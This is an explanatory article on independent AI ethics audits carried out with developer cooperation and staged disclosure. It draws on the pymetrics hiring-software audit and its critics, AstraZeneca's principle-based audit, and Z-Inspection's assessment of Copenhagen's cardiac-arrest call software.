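# Independent ethical audits of AI systems with developer cooperation and staged disclosure

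## What is an ethical audit made with the developer's cooperation?

An ethical audit of an AI system is a structured check of whether the system, or the organisation behind it, conforms to a stated set of moral principles. Researchers and journalists often carry out such audits with no more access than an ordinary customer has. In a cooperative audit, the developer gives outside auditors access that the public does not have, such as to source code, training data, internal documents or staff. In return, the developer usually wants the auditors to keep certain information confidential and to report faults early enough for the developer to fix them before the public hears about them.

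In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) grant that developers have good reasons to withhold commercial secrets, personal data and details that would help someone misuse a system, but add that developers can be tempted to use these reasons to evade scrutiny. They propose giving auditors privileged, secured access to the private material, so that someone other than the developer can test its claims. The auditors get evidence that no outsider could collect, and the developer gets a judgement that carries more weight than its own word.

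### The parts of an audit

Mökander's review of the field, *Auditing of AI* (2023), defines auditing as a structured process in which someone assesses an entity's past or present behaviour for consistency with predefined standards, regulations or norms. An audit needs an auditor, an audited party and a criterion, the standard the auditor judges against. It also needs evidence, a conclusion drawn from that evidence, and an audience that will rely on the conclusion. The audience may be a regulator, a customer, the general public, or only the developer's own management.

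Suppose a company sells a welfare office a chatbot that advises claimants on what benefits they are entitled to, which form to send and whether to appeal against a refusal. The company has publicly promised that every claimant gets equally full advice, however well they write English. If a university team tests that promise, the team is the auditor, the company is the audited party and the promise is the criterion. The chatbot's transcripts would be evidence, and a conclusion might be that the promise holds for questions about entitlement but fails for questions about appeals. The audience would be the welfare office and its claimants.

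*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic assessment, by a qualified party, that gives others assurance about a claim or about compliance with a standard. It uses "evaluation" more broadly, for any activity that measures or analyses a system or the organisation operating it, and "verification" for confirming whether a specific claim is true. Counting a chatbot's wrong answers is therefore an evaluation, and it becomes part of an audit when someone compares the count with a standard and reports the result to others.

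### What makes it ethical

Mökander classifies audits as technical, legal or ethics-based, depending on whether the auditor judges the system against technical specifications, the law or voluntary ethical principles. A technical audit of a chatbot for benefit claimants might check whether it quotes the current benefit rates, and a legal audit might check whether it handles claimants' data lawfully. An ethics-based audit could ask whether it is acceptable for the chatbot not to tell claimants they can appeal, even if no law requires it to.

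Ethics-based auditing is about what a developer ought to do beyond obeying the law. "Ethics-based" refers to the criterion and doesn't imply that the auditor is virtuous. Mökander and Floridi (2021), in *Ethics-based Auditing to Develop Trustworthy AI*, stress that the method does not attempt to codify ethics. It helps people identify and communicate the values a system already embodies, but somebody still has to decide which values it should embody.

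A system can work reliably and still cause harm. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) compare this to a power plant that produces electricity consistently while polluting its surroundings. Ordinary quality assurance would pass the plant, as well as a chatbot that answers promptly and accurately but steers people away from money they are owed.

In practice the three kinds overlap. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited hiring at Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency. The audit divided each group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group and counted a result below 0.80 as a sign of adverse impact. For women in the middle salary band, the ratio at shortlisting was 0.786. The threshold comes from American regulators' guidelines on employee selection and has no numerical equivalent in EU or Spanish law, so the audit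 used it as a voluntary benchmark.

### Four ways to examine one chatbot

Suppose that the benefits chatbot gives people who write in broken English vaguer advice about appeals. The cause is its training data, which came from a telephone helpline whose advisers rushed such callers. A manager saw the problem in an early test and launched the product anyway. How much of this an investigation would uncover depends on who conducts it and what they have access to.

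An internal audit, by the developer's own employees, could uncover all of it before any claimant used the product. Raji, Smart and their co-authors point out that insiders can reach training data and unfinished versions of a model, and that their findings can lead a company to abandon a product before launch. But the company may also suppress those findings, because the auditors report to the people whose decisions they criticise. Raji, Xu and colleagues recall in *Outsider Oversight* (2022) that Google dismissed internal researchers and blocked their critiques of large language models, and that Facebook reportedly suppressed its researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation.

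In a paid consultancy, the developer hires a firm to answer a question the developer has chosen. If the question is whether the chatbot quotes the right benefit rates, the consultants may answer it perfectly and never find the appeals problem. If they do find it, the developer may still control what anyone else hears. Raji and colleagues give the example of HireVue, a hiring-software company that mediated the publication of an audit by the consultancy ORCAA, which resulted in conflicted public reporting. Cooperative auditing differs from consultancy in that the auditors have a say in the questions and can report a conclusion the developer dislikes. A developer may pay for either, so payment alone does not distinguish them.

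Outsiders can also audit a system without the developer's consent. Wilson, in *Algorithm Audits*, calls such work "permissionless". Researchers could pose as thousands of invented claimants, vary only the quality of the English and compare the advice. They would find the unequal treatment and could publish it the next morning, but they could not trace it to the helpline data and would not know that a manager knew. Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, warned that automated queries to a website may break its terms of service and American computer-misuse law. According to *AI auditing* (2024), auditors without a formal tie to the company struggle to get the information they need and are vulnerable to corporate retaliation once they report.

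A cooperative audit could begin with the same test. The university team could then examine the training data, read the early test report and interview the manager. The team could establish the fault, its cause and what the company knew about both, provided the agreement covered all of these.

The Barcelona audit shows the value and limits of inside evidence. Galdón-Clavell worked with about 497,000 of Barcelona Activa's records from 2017 to 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy. Men and women fared about equally overall, and disparities appeared only when she separated the records by salary, age and stage of the process, which nobody could have done from the agency's website. But the agency uses a search platform built by another company, TalentClue, and neither the agency nor the auditor could see the platform's ranking logic. No one kept a record of the candidates the searches left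 out, either. The terms of the funding confined the audit to bias, so privacy and governance, which a preliminary review had marked as potential risks, were left for later.

Strictly speaking, the party that cooperated in Barcelona was the system's user, not its developer. The same distinction would matter for the chatbot, because the welfare office could hand over transcripts, but only the developer could give access to the training data.

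The literature has no settled names for these arrangements. If a chatbot's developer pays a university team under contract to audit the chatbot, the team would be an "external" auditor in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) and a "second-party" auditor in *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024). *AI auditing* would class the team as "internal" because it has a contract with the organization it audits. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) would count its work as self-assessment unless there were robust safeguards against conflicts of interest. Under the definitions in *Outsider Oversight*, the team could be conducting a "third-party" audit and exercising "internal oversight" at the same time. *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) separates the question of who the auditor is from the question of how much the auditor can see. In those terms, the auditor in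 a cooperative audit is an outsider with some of an insider's access.

### How an audit can be both independent and cooperative

An ethical audit can be independent even when the developer cooperates, because the developer supplies evidence but the auditors reach the judgement. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) introduced the term "cooperative audit" in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* to describe their examination of pymetrics, a company that screened job candidates for employers. According to *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025), pymetrics staff introduced the auditors to the system and helped them with the code, and the auditors then formed their judgement without the company. Financial auditing also requires both independence and cooperation. Mökander, drawing on the accounting scholar Michael Power, notes that an audit requires operational independence but works best when both sides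 pursue a common goal.

Cooperation can conflict with independence in several ways. The chatbot's engineers would know which of hundreds of files matter, so the auditors would depend on them for directions, and the engineers could use those directions to influence what the auditors examine. The developer would know about the audit and could tidy up beforehand, which an auditor who doesn't need permission can prevent by keeping the audit secret. The developer could also decline to invite the same team again. Brundage and colleagues observed in 2026 that AI developers typically grant access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication.

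Showing the developer a draft can help correct errors, but it can also let the developer influence the conclusions. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends giving companies a structured chance to correct factual errors while preventing undue influence on the conclusions. For example, the chatbot's developer would be correcting a factual error if it replied that the team had tested an outdated version, but it would be bargaining over the conclusion if it asked the team to replace "fails" with "has room to improve".

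### From housing tests to audits inside companies

The word "audit" came to AI from both accounting and social science. In accounting, an auditor works from the company's own books. The British Parliament began to require company directors to give investors audited financial statements in 1844. In social science, an audit study is a field experiment whose subjects do not know they are being studied. Sandvig and his co-authors trace these studies to economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development, who developed them in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing. Later researchers sent employers matching résumés under different names. In a 2004 experiment, résumés with white-sounding names drew 50 per cent more interview calls than those with black-sounding names.

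Sandvig and colleagues proposed in 2014 to apply this method to internet platforms. They described five designs: reading the platform's code, surveying its users, collecting its outputs automatically, using software to pose as users, and recruiting real people as testers. They expected companies to resist, and wrote that algorithm audits "must have an inherently oppositional character".

They considered something close to a cooperative audit, in which a company would disclose its code to trusted experts who kept it secret, but doubted that it would work. They argued that nobody can tell what an algorithm as complex as a large platform's will do just by reading it, because its behaviour also depends on the data it receives. This objection is weaker when auditors can also run the system on representative data.

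By 2020, Raji, Smart and their co-authors, several of them at Google, had moved the audit inside the company and scheduled it before launch. They audited against the AI principles that companies and public bodies were then publishing; one count found 63 public-private initiatives. They acknowledged the complaint that such principles were vague, but thought them usable as a guide in the absence of formal standards.

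In the same year Brundage and colleagues argued for outside auditors with access to private information. They defined auditing as a structured process that assesses whether an organisation's behaviour is consistent with "relevant principles, regulations, or norms". In 2021 Mökander and Floridi used most of that wording, but not "regulations", to define ethics-based auditing. The pymetrics study was also published that year. By 2026 the proposals had expanded from auditing single products to auditing whole companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors examine a leading AI developer's computing hardware and governance practices as well as its models.

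### What the parties have to agree on

Before the university team sees any of the chatbot's code, the team and the developer must agree on the form of access and the scope of the audit, including which systems, questions and period it covers and which it leaves out. The developer might send files or let the team query a test version. In an embedded assessment, the auditors have access like an employee's, usually in the developer's offices. Access of any kind normally comes with a non-disclosure agreement, a contract that forbids the auditor to reveal specified confidential information.

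Under staged disclosure, the auditors release their findings in steps, usually to the developer first and to the public later. The developer may have a remediation window, say sixty days, to fix a fault before the auditors are allowed to publish it. Editorial control is the auditors' right to decide their report's conclusions and wording.

The version for a wider audience may contain redactions, which remove specified information such as details of the chatbot's training method. The auditors can add a materiality statement, in which they say whether the redactions affect the grounds for the conclusions. The contract may also contain an exit clause, which lets a party withdraw early. The parties can word this clause so that a developer who withdraws also blocks publication of the findings.

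## How did the pymetrics audit work, from contract to publication?

In March 2020 pymetrics, a New York start-up, signed a contract that let computer scientists from Northeastern University in Boston audit its hiring software. The term "cooperative auditing" comes from this audit. Wilson, who led it, later posted the contract and the final report on his web page, so anyone can compare what the parties agreed to with what the auditors did.

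### The product and its promise

Pymetrics used a statistical model to score applicants on how they played twelve short online games adapted from psychological studies, rather than on their CVs. To build a model for a particular job, pymetrics had some of the employer's strong performers in that job, typically 50 to 100, play the same games. The model learned how their play differed from that of other people in pymetrics' database, and it favoured applicants who played like the strong performers.

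A model built like this can reproduce an unfair workforce. If an employer's top-rated staff are nearly all white men, and white men tend to play some of the games differently, the model may prefer white men even though it has no data on anyone's race or sex. Pymetrics promised to catch such models before employers used them. It ran each new model on a "bias group", typically more than 10,000 past players who had reported their sex and race, and compared the groups' pass rates. It said it would not deploy a model that failed this comparison.

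Pymetrics took its standard from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978, the American guidelines behind the Barcelona audit's 0.80 threshold. Under their four-fifths rule, the lowest group's pass rate divided by the highest group's, known as the impact ratio, must be at least 0.8. If 60 per cent of men and 45 per cent of women pass, the ratio is 0.75 and the model fails; at least 48 per cent of women would have to pass for the model to meet the rule. The ratio can change with the pass mark, because two groups may do equally well around the middle of the scale and very differently near the top. Pymetrics said it checked each finished model at two pass marks, the 50th and 70th percentiles of scores.

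### What the contract said

Pymetrics paid Northeastern University $104,465 as a research grant, in three instalments. The last was due within 30 days of the project's end on 31 July 2020, and the final report within 60 days. According to Wilson and colleagues, all the money arrived before they delivered their findings, so pymetrics could not withhold payment over a bad result. The contract's dates allowed that order but did not require it. The auditors had considered working unpaid to avoid any suspicion of bias, but decided this would set a precedent that shut out auditors without other funding and exploited graduate students.

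Either side could end the contract with 90 days' notice. The project was to last only about four months, so to cut it short pymetrics would have had to give notice by early May, before it could know the results of the summer's tests. If it had done so, the auditors would have lost their use of the code and data, but the termination clause gave the company no right to suppress what they had already found.

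Northeastern had to show pymetrics any report 30 days before submitting it for publication. In that time the company could ask for the removal of proprietary information, start fixing any faults the report described and have the fixes mentioned in the text. It could also get up to 30 more days to file a patent. It could not edit the report or "limit dissemination of the research results in any other way", and the university kept "full and final editorial control". Pymetrics could share the report with its clients, but only complete and unedited. The auditors borrowed the 30-day repair period from cybersecurity. They found no violations of the four-fifths rule, so the repair period was not seriously tested in 2020.

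The confidentiality rules covered source code, data and internal manuals. The auditors worked on a virtual machine that pymetrics had set up on Amazon's servers, and they had to delete the data within 24 hours of the project's end. Wilson signed pymetrics' *Non-Competition Agreement* on 25 March. For six months after the project, it barred him from taking work with a competitor if the work would rely on pymetrics' proprietary information, but he remained free to advise anyone on algorithmic fairness.

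Wilson and colleagues also limited what they told the company about their tests. They asked only general questions during a day of introductions, and when they needed more data they did not say why. By their account, pymetrics knew only that they would examine how it trained and tested its models, and that they might use fake data. But the work plan attached to the contract describes the main attack, so pymetrics had notice that the auditors would train a model on a group made up entirely, or 90 per cent, of white men. The plan does not mention the auditors' longest series of tests, which concerned missing data.

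### Eight notebooks and five questions

Pymetrics' data scientists built each model in a notebook, a document that combines program code with its results. The auditors received eight notebooks, including the blank template and seven from finished client projects. Pymetrics chose five of the seven at random from projects in the previous six months. Another came from a client who had asked for extensive changes to the bias tests. The last came with all the data used to train and test the model, and the auditors spent most of their time on it.

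The company, which had more than 600 active client projects that year, drew this small sample itself. The auditors acknowledged that they were assuming good faith. As a check, after finishing their analysis, they watched a pymetrics data scientist build and deploy a model, and the process matched the notebooks.

They asked five questions:

1. Does the code apply the four-fifths rule correctly?
2. Do the models use race or sex as an input?
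3. Can corrupt or dishonest data get a biased model past the tests?
4. Do safeguards exist against mistakes or misconduct by pymetrics' own staff?
5. Do any assumptions made in preparing the data distort the bias tests?

The auditors answered the first two questions by reading the code, which correctly calculated the impact ratio for all seven groups that pymetrics had promised to compare: men, women, and Asian, Black, Hispanic, white and multiracial people. The models received no demographic data or obvious stand-ins for it, such as postcodes.

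For the third question, the auditors imagined a dishonest employer who wanted pymetrics to approve a biased model. Such an employer might submit only white men as its strong performers, or have one employee play the games 50 times and present the results as 50 people. The auditors tried training groups that were too small, groups whose play was very unbalanced, and groups overloaded with white men. Every path through the code led to the bias test. The software either found no model that met the four-fifths rule and stopped, or found one that met the rule despite the bad data. The auditors counted both outcomes as failed attacks.

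On the fourth question, the auditors found that nothing in the notebook prevented a data scientist from skipping the bias test and uploading the model anyway, and the company's servers did not repeat the test. Pymetrics instead required the data scientist to complete a checklist of more than 100 questions, copying in the pass rates by hand, and a second data scientist to review it. The auditors judged this a reasonable safeguard, since deliberate fraud would require two people to collude. They did not try to get a faulty model past the reviewers, because they had ruled out insider attacks.

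### The tests on missing data

Players sometimes skipped a game or lost their connection, which left gaps in their results. Pymetrics filled each gap with the median among all players. If Black players left more gaps than others and also tended to play differently, this would make their results look more like everyone else's than they really were. A model could then pass the bias test on the filled-in data when it would have failed on complete data.

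The auditors describe their tests most fully in *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process* (Wilson, Mislove and colleagues), a report they wrote without company co-authors. They found that some groups, Black players in particular, tended to have more missing results. Depending on the statistical test, they also found significant differences in play in 18 to 33 per cent of the comparisons between racial groups and 30 to 47 per cent of those between men and women.

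The auditors then tested how accurate the median was as a substitute for missing results. Of the 10,786 players in the bias group, 8,120 had no missing results. The auditors deleted between 10 and 50 per cent of these players' results at random, filled them in using seven different methods and compared the estimates with the true values. The median was the least accurate method, and the most accurate was a decision tree, which predicts a missing result from the player's other results.

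But the error made little difference to the bias test. When the auditors retested pymetrics' original model with the gaps filled in each of the seven ways, its impact ratio stayed above 0.8 at every pass mark up to the 80th percentile. They concluded that using the median had not made an unfair model look fair. This was strong evidence about one model for one client, the only one for which they had the data.

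The auditors also trained new models on data filled in by the other methods. The decision tree produced the fairest model overall, but its recall, the share of strong performers it recognised, fell from 0.75 to 0.68. Extra trees, which averages several decision trees, produced a model about as fair as the original, with a recall of 0.77. The auditors suggested that this method might be the best choice, but warned that the result might not hold for other clients' data. They could use only five trees because the machine pymetrics provided lacked the memory for more.

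Their verdict was that pymetrics "passed the audit", subject to its limitations and to a long list of things they had not examined.

### What the audit left out

Some of the exclusions were part of the deal. Before the audit began, the auditors agreed not to question three of the company's choices:

- the four-fifths rule as the measure of fairness;
- the categories of race, ethnicity and sex, which meant that they would not test combined groups such as Black women;
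- the practice of checking for bias only after training a model, when other methods intervene before or during training.

The auditors list other omissions that they do not attribute to an agreement. They did not examine whether the games measure real abilities or predict job performance, questions they considered beyond their competence as computer scientists. They took no position on whether it is ethical to select people this way. They did not examine privacy, cybersecurity or the company's other products, and they had no data from a new set of numerical and logical games. They did not audit the yearly checks in which pymetrics re-tested its models on real applicants, although the work plan had included a walkthrough of that process.

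The exclusion of combined groups can change the result of an audit. Suppose that equal numbers of white men, white women, Black men and Black women apply for a job, with these invented pass rates:

| | Men | Women | Men and women together |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 50% | 60% | 55% |
| Black | 60% | 38% | 49% |
| Both races together | 55% | 49% | |

Women pass at 49 per cent and men at 55, a ratio of 0.89. Black applicants pass at 49 per cent and white applicants at 55, also a ratio of 0.89. The model therefore passes the tests for sex and race. But Black women pass at 38 per cent, against 60 per cent for the most successful groups, a ratio of only 0.63. The separate comparisons by race and sex don't show this gap because the high pass rates of Black men and white women raise the overall rates for Black applicants and for women.

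Wilson and colleagues defended the exclusion on legal grounds. They write that pymetrics had been interested in studying combined groups, but the regulators did not recognise such groups. If the company chose a less accurate model to meet a standard the regulators had not set, it might expose itself to a legal dispute. That risk is a reason for pymetrics to be careful about changing its models, but a weaker reason for not measuring the pass rates, since the auditors could have reported a ratio for Black women without asking the company to act on it.

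### What the critics said

The auditors and pymetrics published a joint paper in 2021 at FAccT, a leading academic conference on the fairness of algorithms. A year later, the same conference published *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022), which attacked the paper as its main example of research with a conflict of interest. Pymetrics had funded the work and set limits on its scope. Four of the eight authors were pymetrics employees, and its chief executive, Frida Polli, was listed last, a position computer scientists often reserve for the senior author. Wilson sat on FAccT's executive committee when the conference accepted the paper.

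Young and her co-authors conceded that the findings might have been the same under other arrangements, but they doubted that anyone would have submitted the paper if it had contradicted the company's claims.

Wilson and colleagues state that pymetrics staff contributed to the paper's background, design and discussion, but did not write or alter the audit's methods or results. The contract required only a report, and the two sides decided on a joint paper only after the audit. The contract is a partial answer to the objection from Young and her co-authors, because pymetrics could not have stopped the university from publishing a damning report. But they are probably right about the joint publication, because no clause obliged the company's staff to co-author a damning paper.

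The two texts differ on one result. The joint paper says that the auditors could not find an alternative model that beat the original on fairness or predictive performance, and omits the figures "for brevity". In their own report, the auditors call the decision-tree model the fairest and say that the extra-trees model did slightly better on recall. The difference is small, and there is no evidence that pymetrics asked for the change, but readers can see it only because the auditors also published their own report. That report is also incomplete. At pymetrics' request, the auditors removed the section on how the company trains its models, and they refer readers to the joint paper for a version without the secrets.

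The other main complaint was about scope. Young and colleagues called the four-fifths rule a very narrow account of fairness, and argued that products like pymetrics' protect employers from discrimination claims more than they help workers. Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury (2022) observed in *A Silicon Valley love triangle* that technical audits of hiring tools compare outcomes across legally protected groups but often fail to examine the assumptions behind the tools' claims. One of pymetrics' assumptions was that the way people play games reveals how well they will do a job. The auditors themselves called this an open question, and urged pymetrics to publish the validation results it had shown them in confidence.

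They defended the narrow scope as necessary for a clear answer. Pymetrics had written down what it promised, so they could determine whether it kept the promise. But the public may think the audit covered more than it did. Young and colleagues found that pymetrics advertised its product as "independently audited". The company post they cite is dated 13 May 2020, more than two months before the audit ended. The contract had allowed a press release about the audit's existence from the start. When Polli later welcomed a New York City law on hiring tools, she told the press that pymetrics had hired the Northeastern team to ensure that its tests had no disparate impact on race or sex, according to Axios' *Taming the wild west of AI-based hiring*. The team had in fact read the code behind seven models and re-tested one of them.

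### What became of the product

Harver, another hiring-software company, bought pymetrics in 2022. In June 2023 the auditing firm BABL AI reviewed the product under the New York law, which requires yearly bias audits. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2023) covers the combined groups that the 2020 audit left out. All the ratios were above 0.8, the lowest was 0.87 for Asian women, and the overall verdict was "PASS". Pymetrics had done the testing itself, and BABL AI checked its documents, interviewed its staff and inspected samples of the data. An undated Harver summary on the website of the bank Standard Chartered reports a ratio of 0.99 between women and men.

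These favourable figures came from pooling applicants for many different jobs. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained records of about 4.2 million applications that pymetrics' models scored between December 2018 and December 2022, covering 1,746 positions at 156 employers. When they pooled the data, they too found no ratio below 0.8. Of the Black applicants, 52.5 per cent passed, compared with 58.3 per cent of white applicants, a ratio of about 0.90.

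When they tested each position separately, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 82 of the 772 positions with enough data, or 10.6 per cent. They counted a position only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant after correcting for the number of positions tested. The 82 positions received nearly 40,000 applications from Black applicants, about a quarter of all the applications Black applicants made.

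Pooling can hide such cases because a position that favours one group cancels out a position that favours another. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses, which could look fair overall. They argue that the American guidelines call for a separate test of each job. Pymetrics' own procedure, which the Northeastern auditors quoted in their report, also required staff to repeat the test for every combination of position and location.

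Almost 44 per cent of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black women, so the 2020 exclusion of combined groups left out a problem that was common in the product's actual use. This figure is not directly comparable with the one for Black applicants as a whole, because it measures Black women against the most successful of several combined groups, which tends to set a higher standard.

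None of this proves that the 2020 auditors made a mistake. They had checked whether pymetrics tested its models on the bias group before deployment, and the people who later apply for a particular job may differ from that group. The auditors had raised this worry, but took some reassurance from the company's promise to re-test models on real applicants and retire any that failed. They had not audited the re-testing. The later figures suggest that the re-testing missed some unfair models, or caught them only after many people had applied.

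Adverse impact can be grounds for an investigation, but it does not prove that an employer broke the law. During the investigation, the employer may show that the test serves a business need. Bommasani and colleagues add that a 2025 executive order by President Trump has put this whole branch of American discrimination law in doubt.

The 2026 study is also relevant to the criticism of company influence. The researchers worked under an agreement with pymetrics that closely resembles the Northeastern contract. The company had 30 days to review a draft, could demand the removal of confidential information and could start repairs, but could not veto publication. This time the researchers published findings that were bad for the company. Harver did not respond to a request for comment for *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Bommasani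 and colleagues fear that their results may discourage other companies from sharing data voluntarily, and recommend that legislators consider requiring companies to give researchers access.

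## Whose ethical standard does the audit apply?

The pymetrics auditors tested the company against a fairness rule it had already adopted, and they agreed not to question the rule. Auditors can instead take the standard from an outside body's framework, or rely on the judgement of experts and the people the system affects.

The choice of standard affects what the auditors look for. The benefits chatbot's developer had promised only that every claimant would get equally full advice. Auditors who used the European Union's guidelines on trustworthy AI would also ask how the company protects claimants' privacy and who is responsible for the chatbot's mistakes. Claimants might raise a more practical problem, such as being unable to reach a human adviser before an appeal deadline.

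With little regulation in force, auditors have often used a firm's own AI principles, industry standards or guidelines, as Schiff and colleagues (2024) note in *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing*.

### AstraZeneca's own principles

AstraZeneca, a drug company, uses AI to search for new medicines, analyse medical images and sort reports of side effects. In November 2020 its board published five principles for its use of data and AI, which should be private and secure, explainable and transparent, fair, accountable, and "human-centric and socially beneficial". A year later a professional services firm audited the company against these principles. In *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, Mökander and Floridi (2022) describe the preparations and the audit, which they followed for 12 months.

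The principles were too general to test, so AstraZeneca broke each into more concrete statements. One statement under "fair" begins "We endeavour to use robust, inclusive datasets". An auditor can check whether the staff tried to do this, but the staff could try and still end up with poor data.

The audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 person-hours. The auditors examined how the company governed AI as a whole, then looked more closely at selected projects. They interviewed managers and developers and read documents, but they did not review source code or datasets or test any models. One employee said, "I don't see what this has to do with AI?" The audit was for decision-makers inside the company.

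Mökander and Floridi observed the audit but did not conduct it. They joined weekly online meetings, read working documents and interviewed 18 people for one to two hours each. They took notes instead of recording the interviews, to put people at ease. They do not name the audit firm because they signed a non-disclosure agreement with it.

AstraZeneca struggled to decide which systems its principles covered. Its internal audit staff feared that a narrow definition of AI would miss risks, while some managers and statisticians feared that a broad one would add bureaucracy to long-established methods. The company settled on a list of examples. An ordinary statistical test during data analysis was outside the scope, but an automated test that assigned patients to arms of a clinical trial was inside it. The company had no full inventory of its AI systems, so the auditors depended on its business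 units to pick projects for closer review.

The business units also understood risk differently. Research staff, many of whom worked with patient data, thought of harm to patients, while commercial staff thought of money and contracts. Even during the audit, parts of the company did not know about the document that set out the principles. Neither AstraZeneca nor the auditors could fully see what data outside suppliers had used for their systems. One employee had asked for the training data but did not get it. Mökander and Floridi warn that a company may outsource its riskiest projects if its principles apply only to the systems it builds itself.

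The AstraZeneca study concludes that an audit of this kind can verify claims about how a company manages its AI, but not about the effects a self-learning system may have over time. The study did not measure whether the audit changed any system's behaviour, and it does not report how well AstraZeneca met its principles.

AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctoral studentship, which the University of Oxford administered. The two researchers acknowledge that such funding can create pressure to produce findings the company wants, and say that they set clear boundaries about their role. Three AstraZeneca employees who had commented on earlier versions of the study later co-wrote *Challenges and Best Practices in Corporate AI Governance* (2024) with them. The 2022 study includes unflattering details, such as the staff who had not heard of the compliance document, but readers cannot check the researchers'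 selection against the auditors' own report.

A company audited against its own principles can hardly object that the standard is unfair, and at AstraZeneca the approaching audit prompted managers to discuss the principles with their teams. The disadvantage is that the company decides both what to promise and what the promise means. Wu (2024) argues in *Capturing the unobservable in AI development* that auditors who start from a fixed list of values may overlook whatever does not fit the list, and uses AstraZeneca as an example. Wu writes that the auditor turned the principles into testable statements, but by Mökander and Floridi's account the company did this itself, which makes Wu's criticism stronger.

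Wu proposes that observers watch developers at work and record the ethical choices they make, without deciding beforehand which values matter. Wu tried this for three months in the AI lab of a Swiss-Maltese foundation. This method could reveal choices that developers never write down, but on its own it gives the auditor no standard for judging them.

### The EU guidelines and Z-Inspection

An outside framework prevents the developer from choosing an easy standard for itself. In April 2019 a group of experts appointed by the European Commission published the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which are not legally binding. The guidelines start from four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, which roughly means that people can understand how a system reaches its results. The group used these to derive seven requirements, listed in the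 table below.

They are also very general. Vetter, Amann and colleagues (2023), in *Lessons Learned from Assessing Trustworthy AI in Practice*, found that many questions in the official checklist did not apply to the systems they assessed. For example, much of the technical robustness section was about cyber-attacks, but the devices they examined were not connected to the internet.

Vetter and colleagues use a method called Z-Inspection to apply the guidelines to particular systems. A team of computer scientists began it as a university project, found that they could not judge a system's medical or ethical implications by themselves, and recruited experts from other fields. The assessors volunteer or do the work as part of their research, and they take no money from the people responsible for developing or using the systems. By 2023 they had assessed four medical systems and one that monitored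 heathland by satellite.

In the set-up phase, the assessors and the owners establish who requested the assessment, what will happen to the results, which parts of the system the assessment covers and whether it leaves out anyone important. They also settle how to handle the owners' intellectual property, which may mean signing non-disclosure agreements or limiting what the assessors can publish.

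The rules on conflicts of interest have changed over time. Futurium's *Z-inspection*, an early outline on the European Commission's website, required inspectors to have no conflicts with the organisation under inspection or the makers of the inspection tools before an inspection could start. Under a procedure in place by 2021, assessors would also record any conflicts that came to light later and disclose them to whoever had requested the inspection. They also came to exclude outside vendors from the assessment team. In some cases only the owners may talk to the vendor, and the owners must declare that they have no compromising ties to it.

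The assess phase begins with workshops in which the owners present the system and the experts work out who would use it, on whom and in what circumstances. Vetter and colleagues noticed that owners tended to control the account of how their system would affect people, so they ask for precise claims with evidence. Groups of experts then describe the problems independently and in their own words. They match each problem to one or more of the EU's requirements so that a doctor and a programmer can compare their findings. Finally, they merge the results into a single list.

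In the resolve phase, the team recommends changes and may arrange for later checks. The owners are free to ignore the recommendations.

The method also works with other standards. For a South Korean project to explain genetic risk scores for diabetes, *Co-design for Trustworthy AI* (Beuthan, Coffee and colleagues, 2026) combined the EU guidelines with the Council of Europe's procedure for assessing effects on human rights.

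### Cardiac arrest calls in Copenhagen

The best-documented Z-Inspection case is about software that analyses calls to Copenhagen's emergency number. The city's dispatchers had been missing about a quarter of cardiac arrests outside hospital, and a patient's chance of survival falls by roughly 10 per cent for every minute without resuscitation. The software, built by the Danish start-up Corti, transcribes the call and alerts the dispatcher if it detects signs of cardiac arrest. The emergency service began using it in autumn 2020.

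*On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues, 2021) reports the assessment. About 30 people took part in the main phase, including philosophers, lawyers, doctors, social scientists and computer scientists. They worked with Stig Nikolaj Blomberg of the emergency service, who had led the team that commissioned and tested the software. As in Barcelona, the cooperating party was the organisation using the system, but here it had also specified the design and supplied the training data.

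The assessors kept Corti out of the assessment because of its possible conflict of interest and did not sign a non-disclosure agreement with it, so they never saw how the model worked. They did get anonymised data from the emergency service's clinical trial, which allowed them to reproduce the trial's results.

They published a list of ten problems, which the table summarises under the EU's seven requirements.

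| EU requirement | Problems in Copenhagen |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Unclear whether dispatchers should obey the alerts; only the dispatchers, not the patients, gave written consent to the trial |
| Technical robustness and safety | More false alarms than dispatchers produced; possible weakness to cyber-attacks; unclear whether the software was a medical device and whether the authorities had checked its safety sufficiently |
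| Privacy and data governance | Unclear protection of callers' personal data |
| Transparency | No way for dispatchers to see why an alert appeared |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Training data that probably lacked enough variety in language and accent; trials without a diverse group of patients or dispatchers |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Unclear benefit |
| Accountability | None listed |

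The empty last row shows how sorting problems into categories can leave one out. Earlier in the same paper, the assessors explain that an injured patient would struggle to prove the software was defective, because its workings are a trade secret. This is an accountability problem, but it isn't among the ten problems sorted.

The most serious doubt was whether the software was beneficial, since its purpose was to save lives. When the emergency service ran the software on 108,607 recorded calls from 2014, the software recognised cardiac arrests in a median of 44 seconds, compared with 54 for the dispatchers. The service then ran a randomised trial on 5,242 live calls. The software again detected more cardiac arrests than dispatchers working alone, but showing dispatchers the alerts did not significantly improve their recognition of cardiac arrest. The software was already in use when the service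 published this result.

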